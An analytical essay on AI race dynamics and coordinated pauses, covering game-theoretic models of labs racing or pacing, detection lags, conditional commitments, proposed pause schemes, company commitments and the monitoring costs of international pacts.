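Fudenberg and Koh illustrate the model with a safety speed of 1/2 and a discount rate of 3. At full speed, a firm's own progress raises its profits at a rate of 2 (called *α*), and its rival's progress lowers them at a rate of 1 (*β*). Suppose the hazard is the same everywhere above the threshold. A firm that slows to the speed of safety research gives up half its progress, which costs it 1 in profit growth. If its rival slows too, it regains 0.5, so slowing together costs each firm only 0.5. In return, they avoid the hazard. This gives three cases:

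- **Hazard below 0.5:** Avoiding the danger isn't worth the cost even if both firms slow down. Racing is an equilibrium and pacing isn't.
- **Hazard between 0.5 and 1:** Slowing down is worthwhile only if the rival does the same. Both racing and pacing are equilibria.
- **Hazard above 1:** It is worth slowing down for a while even if the rival keeps racing. Of the two, only pacing is an equilibrium.

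The middle case resembles the assurance game, and the lowest is ordinary competition. None of the three is a prisoner's dilemma, because if either firm speeds up, the other sees it immediately and can race too. Cheating therefore leads to the race both wanted to avoid.

This is good news only from the firms' point of view, because they count only their own lost profits as the harm from a disaster. A hazard of 0.4 is in the lowest category, yet it means about a 33 percent chance of disaster per time unit.

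In the middle case, firms can easily remain stuck in a race. Fudenberg and Koh give an example in which a firm with a small lead slows down and lets its rival catch up, but the rival never slows. The leader ends up with 0.3396, compared with 0.3448 if it had kept racing. This loss of less than 2 percent is enough to keep both firms racing if each expects the other to race.

Timing also matters. With a constant hazard of 0.9, the paper's formulas imply that two firms that are level with each other would pause to let safety catch up only if they had raced past the threshold for less than about 0.12 time units. After that, they would lose too much by waiting.

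### When progress is hidden

A lab's rivals usually see the models it has released, not the ones it is still testing. Fudenberg and Koh model this by adding a fixed lag between building a capability and deploying it. Until the capability is deployed, it is invisible to the other firm, earns nothing and poses no danger.

The lag gives a firm time to cheat by racing while its rival is still pacing. When the rival notices and starts racing too, the cheat keeps the lead it has built. Compared with pacing, secret racing improves profit growth by 1 minus the hazard. After the rival responds, the improvement is only 0.5 minus the hazard. The table uses the same values as before and assumes a constant hazard above the threshold. The last column is calculated from the paper's formula.

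| Hazard | Net effect of racing before the rival responds | Net effect afterwards | Longest lag at which pacing survives |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.6 | +0.4 | −0.1 | 0.09 |
| 0.8 | +0.2 | −0.3 | 0.35 |
| 0.9 | +0.1 | −0.4 | 0.61 |
| 1 or more | 0 or less | −0.5 or less | Any |

Pacing can therefore survive a longer detection lag when the danger is greater. At a hazard of 0.6, a firm that cheats gains a lot while its rival is unaware and loses little in the race that follows, so even a short lag makes cheating worthwhile. At 0.9, the risk of disaster cancels most of the gain, and the race that follows is much worse than pacing. These lags have no fixed length in months, so only their relative lengths are informative. Pacing is never guaranteed, because both firms racing is also a Nash equilibrium at every lag.

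A lab decides whether to cheat based on how much danger it believes it is in. If it puts the hazard at 0.6 while its rival puts it at 0.9, it will be tempted to cheat by a lag that its rival considers harmless.

The real lag between internal and public models has recently been short. *Internal Deployment in the AI Act* (2025), in a later revision, quotes an estimate from METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models for dangerous abilities, that the best internal models were on average about two months ahead of the best public ones in early 2026. But many researchers expect labs to become more secretive. In the interviews for *AI Researchers' Views on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions* (2026), half of the 20 people who clearly addressed the question expected labs to keep models capable of AI research internal, and only 20 percent expected labs to release them.

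Podcaster Dwarkesh Patel (2026) agrees, arguing in *Anthropic & OpenAI should release their secret internal models* that preparing a model for the public takes effort that a leading lab would rather spend on building the next one. As progress speeds up, the same two-month lag before release would hide a larger difference in capability. Labs may also hold models back out of caution. Mills (2026), in *Anthropic and OpenAI employees fear unreleased AI models are too unsafe*, reports that staff at both companies doubt whether their strongest models can be released at all.

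Patel proposes that no lab should be allowed to use a model to build its successor until the public has had access to it for at least 90 days. He argues that a model too dangerous to release is also too dangerous to trust with designing the next one. If he is right, a hidden model can be dangerous before it is deployed, contrary to what Fudenberg and Koh assume, and a firm that keeps its side of an agreement could be in danger without knowing it.

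Patel's rule would prevent a lab from building a long series of secret models, each with the help of the last. It would be less useful for showing that a lab had stopped, because a lab that stopped training today could keep releasing finished models for months. It would also reveal how close rivals are to each other, which can encourage them to cut corners.

Fudenberg and Koh suggest shortening the lag by letting outside evaluators such as METR follow a lab's internal work. This has begun on a small scale with METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026), for which Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI gave METR access to their most capable internal models. But each company could withdraw without the public finding out, and METR tried not to invite comparisons between the companies. A lab reading the report would learn something about the dangers of its rivals' models, but not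 whether any rival had slowed down.

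## How can labs and states make promises to stop that others can rely on?

A conditional commitment is a promise to slow or stop that takes effect, or stays in force, only if others do the same. It protects a lab from having to stop alone, which is its worst outcome in both the assurance game and the prisoner's dilemma. But if lab A promises to stop once lab B has stopped, and B promises to stop once A has, both can keep racing indefinitely without breaking their promises.

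The labs therefore need a trigger that binds all of them at the same time. They also have to agree on what they will stop doing, how others can check that they have stopped, and when they may start again.

### A pause that starts with a failed test

In 2023, Alaga and Schuett, in *Coordinated pausing*, proposed a scheme with all of these parts. It has five steps:

1. Developers test their most advanced models for dangerous capabilities, such as helping someone to make a biological weapon.
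2. If a model fails, its developer stops training it and stops developing and deploying similar models.
3. The other developers learn of the result and pause work on their own similar models.
4. The developer contains the model, finds out why it failed and tries to make it safer.
5. Developers resume only when they reach certain safety thresholds.

Developers would also restrict access to similar models already in use. They can't do that with a model that anyone can download, so a developer that joined the scheme would have to stop releasing its frontier models openly.

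The scheme could rest on public pressure, an agreement between labs, a shared auditor or the law. With a shared auditor, one organisation tests several labs' models and notifies all of the labs when any model fails. If the auditor's standard contract requires this notice, each lab knows that the others have received it too. This makes the trigger, a failed test, common knowledge, which a private email from one lab to another might not do.

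Alaga and Schuett leave open how badly a model must do to fail and which other models count as similar. Labs would be most likely to disagree on these points, since a lab about to overtake its rivals has a strong reason to argue that its own model is different.

Checking compliance is also difficult. By default, the scheme would rely on developers' goodwill. So did the voluntary commitments that seven companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, made to the White House in July 2023. The companies promised, among other things, to test their models before release, but set up no mechanism to monitor whether they did. Alaga and Schuett suggest whistleblower programmes, or an outside body with the right to read documents, interview staff and attend meetings.

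Companies that agree to pause together may also break competition law. Felstead (2025), in *Enabling Frontier Lab Collaboration to Mitigate AI Safety Risks*, lists an agreed pause as one way labs could cooperate and output restrictions as one antitrust concern. Competitors that jointly hold back products leave customers with less choice, whatever their motive. Felstead argues that the possibility of an antitrust case may deter labs even if they would win it, and suggests new legislation or guidance from regulators to clarify what is allowed. Using an auditor would spare labs from exchanging sensitive information directly, but their agreement to stop could still raise antitrust concerns.

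### What AI leaders have offered

In June 2026, Anthropic called for a system in which governments and developers decide together when to slow down (The Business Times, *Anthropic calls for AI pause button to let humans take stock*, 2026). Three months later, *We Must Pace the Frontier* (Amodei, 2026) set out a three-step plan. Anthropic would take only the first step regardless of what others did. It committed to giving outside evaluators, such as METR, ongoing access similar to an employee's so that they could check whether it was keeping its safety commitments. The second step includes limits on the rate of progress and depends on other companies in democratic countries and, for legal reasons, partly on their governments. The third is an agreement with authoritarian states.

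Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, called the evaluators a "great idea" and said his company would follow suit, according to ABC News' *AI rivals found rare agreement on safety* (2026). He added that OpenAI didn't need to wait for a law or an antitrust exemption before addressing safety. OpenAI made this promise within days of a close rival's move, but it promised only to give evaluators access, which loses a lab little ground in the race. Neither company committed to slowing down by any particular amount. The evaluators could still be important, because they could check a later promise to slow down.

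Amodei thinks the most feasible agreement with China would be a ban on a few obviously dangerous uses of AI, such as making biological weapons. He thinks an agreement to test models before release would be harder, and a speed limit on AI that improves itself harder still. In the same essay, he asked Washington not to sell powerful chips to China. *Beijing calls Amodei's AI slowdown plan a Cold War script* (Stan, 2026) reports that China's commerce ministry criticised the essay within two days.

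By early December, no joint limit on speed had followed. Anthropic had announced some steps of its own, including a 14-day wait before it uses a new model to help build the next one, according to AsiaOne's *Anthropic CEO says US should only pause AI development if China does too* (2026). The wait is much shorter than the 90 days of public access that Patel proposed. On 6 December, Amodei wrote that the US industry should pause only as part of a global move that included China. *Anthropic CEO backs AI pause on one condition* (Betz, 2026) reports that he also wants the pause to be verifiable.

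Amodei put the chance of China joining a pause at "very low", though he thought it worth trying. He thought a more realistic option was a slowdown in which export controls hold China back and China also limits its own development because AI threatens the Communist Party. Neither side would have to trust the other's promises.

### Should one lab stop first?

In November 2026, a public argument broke out over whether a worried lab should wait for a deal before stopping. The blogger Scott Alexander had written a post against the view that companies and countries should stop whether or not others do, and that worried employees should quit. He called this view SURA, short for "stop unilaterally, raise awareness". In a reply to critics, quoted in *Better Analogies to Joining the AI Race* (Pace, 2026), Alexander says his first choice is a mutual pause that includes governments, and his second is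 a pause among the companies most concerned about safety.

If neither is possible, Alexander would prefer those companies to be ahead. They would widen their lead, pause together just before AI became extremely dangerous, and use the time to make it safe. Decker (2026) supports this view in *Three Points About AI Safety*, arguing that caution slows companies down, so they need a lead to be cautious. If the leaders stopped now, the companies behind would catch up, and everyone would take more risks.

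Vitalik Buterin (2026), in *Contra Scott on SURA*, objects that this amounts to racing because you believe you are the good side. His objection has force even if the companies are sincere, because a rival that sees a lab speeding up can't tell whether the lab plans to stop later, and has reason to speed up too.

Irving thinks Alexander is attacking the weakest kind of unilateral pause. In Irving's version, the lab moves its capability researchers to safety and product work during the pause, and resumes if others don't follow. It defines the pause to suit its own organisation, which is easier than negotiating a common definition, and later adapts it to what others do. But Alexander's definition, quoted in Mowshowitz's (2026) *Scott Alexander’s Against SURA Seems Deeply Confused*, covers only people with "no plan for what happens if race dynamics continue anyway".

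Irving and Alexander disagree about whether a lab would more readily promise to stop outright or to stop if others do. The conditional promise seems easier to get, but Irving replies that it obliges a company to act on ambiguous evidence about its rivals, which companies rarely do. If a competitor releases nothing for four months, for example, it may have paused, or it may be training a very large model.

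Alexander's side could answer that Irving's pause only postpones the problem, because the lab must still judge whether others have followed. But while it is unsure, a lab under Irving's plan stays stopped, whereas one that has made a conditional promise keeps racing. The choice therefore depends partly on how far a lab falls behind while it waits.

*Agreements Have a Clock* (Gan, 2026) gives an example of two countries, one six months behind the other. The follower gets most of its progress from the leader's discoveries and has less left to copy as it draws closer, so it needs 12 months, not six, to catch a leader that has stopped. If the leader spends those 12 months on safety research, the chance of catastrophe falls from 80 to 29 percent, almost as low as the 27 percent when both countries pause for a year.

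These figures support Irving, but they are based on the assumption that the first country to finish developing the technology ends the danger from the other. If the follower's programme remains dangerous, the leader's pause lowers the risk only from 99 to 94 percent. A lab only a few weeks ahead would also have much less time to wait.

### How long could states keep a pact?

Gan focuses mainly on a joint pause, in which two countries agree to stop advancing AI for 36 months while they continue safety research. In Gan's example, each country gets a payoff of 2.5 if both comply and 1.0 if both race. If one secretly advances and the other doesn't respond, the first gets 3.2 and the other gets 0.6. This is a prisoner's dilemma, so without monitoring both would race.

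Monitoring gives the cheated country a chance to restart within the response window, the time it has before restarting would be too late. If it discovers the breach and restarts within the window, the cheat's payoff falls from 3.2 to 1.0. If the probability of this is *q*, cheating is worth 3.2 − 2.2*q* on average, which is no more than the 2.5 from complying when *q* is at least 32 percent. Monitoring this good turns the prisoner's dilemma into something like an assurance game, so both countries racing is still an equilibrium.

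The pact raises each country's payoff from 1.0 to 2.5, so neither will pay more than 1.5 for monitoring. The pact can hold only while the monitoring needed to deter a secret advance costs no more than that.

That cost rises over time. Both countries keep installing chips during the pause, and Gan assumes that computing power doubles every six months. A secret programme that starts later has more chips and catches up sooner, even though the visible gap between the countries hasn't changed. The other side then has less time to discover the breach, so it must look harder. The costs below follow from Gan's figures.

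| Months into the pause | Response window (months) | Cost of enough monitoring | Worth paying for a gain of 1.5? |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 12.00 | 0.86 | Yes |
| 12 | 8.61 | 1.20 | Yes |
| 18 | 7.10 | 1.46 | Yes |
| 24 | 5.74 | 1.80 | No |

The cost of monitoring reaches 1.5 at month 18.9. If monitoring were twice as expensive, it would cost 1.72 even at the start, so the countries would never sign. If it were half as expensive, the pact would hold through month 31.8, after which a cheat could no longer catch up before the pause was due to end. If a country reacts slowly, needing two months to restart its programme, the pact holds only until month 10.9.

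Countries could presumably gain time by limiting new chips as well as training runs. Gan's own suggestions include committing both sides to equal amounts of safety research, which makes cooperation more valuable and extends the pact to month 25.5.

Closely matched rivals have more difficulty making a pact to stop. A follower that is six months behind but has as much computing power as the leader could catch up in 4.4 months. The two could not begin a pact at the original monitoring cost, but they could at half that cost.

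A pact has to be worth keeping for the weaker side too. This weakens the case for keeping chips from China, even though a weaker follower takes longer to catch up. If the leader expects 55 percent of the control that a race would decide, instead of half, the follower gains less from cooperating and has more reason to cheat. The last date then falls from month 18.9 to month 10.8.

Gan chose the payoffs without evidence, so the months are not forecasts. Catching up also might not be decisive. In the example, a follower that cheats from the first day overtakes the paused leader, but the leader restarts on schedule and still completes the technology first. The response window matters only if a temporary lead is valuable in itself, perhaps because a state could use it to coerce its rival.

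The threat to restart must also be believable. In the example, a race has a 40 percent chance of ending in catastrophe. When Gan raises this to 80 percent, the leader would rather stay paused than restart after a breach, so no amount of monitoring deters the follower. Safety research lowers the risk enough for the threat to work by month 6.1, and the pact is then possible until month 10.4. If a race has only a 28 percent chance of catastrophe, the threat is believable from the start, but the countries gain so little from cooperating that the pact fails almost at once.

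Irving's lab would face a similar difficulty. The more frightened it sounds, the less its rivals will believe that it would resume.

### The cost of openness

In Gan's model, monitoring uses resources but exposes no secrets. The political scientists Andrew Coe and Jane Vaynman argued in 2020 that arms control is rare because the transparency needed to show compliance can threaten a country's security. Inspectors who could confirm that no data centre was training a forbidden model might also learn where the data centres were and how they were protected, which would help anyone planning to sabotage them. If the harm from exposed secrets were added to Gan's example, no pact could begin if that harm exceeded about three-quarters of the cost of the inspections.

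Inspections may not need to be thorough to deter cheating, since a 32 percent chance of discovery is enough in the example. But this will do little to reassure a country that doubts whether its rival calculates this way, because a rival that cheated anyway would succeed 68 percent of the time.

Negotiators could also choose checks that reveal less. Gan discusses a plan by the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, in which inspectors count chips, audit data centres and allow training only in audited clusters. These checks needn't reveal how a model works, although the same plan would make research transparent too. Third-party evaluators inside a lab could limit the exposure further if they saw its methods but told its rivals only whether it had kept its promise. Anthropic and OpenAI might both trust METR to do that, but it is harder to think of an organisation that the US and Chinese governments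 would both trust.

Eoghan Stafford and Robert Trager propose a pact in which the leader also shares knowledge with a laggard in return for the laggard's restraint. The laggard gets some of the technology's benefits without having to win the race, and the leader has less need to cut corners to stay ahead. The Non-Proliferation Treaty similarly offers help with civilian nuclear technology to states that forgo nuclear weapons.

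The laggard could take the knowledge and then race anyway, and the leader can't take it back, so the leader would be wise to share it in stages. Anything that makes the laggard more capable also brings it closer to the leader, which leaves less time to respond to a breach. Sharing safety research avoids this problem in Gan's model, where such research doesn't speed up capability. But a state that hopes to win the race may not consider safety research much of a reward for giving up.
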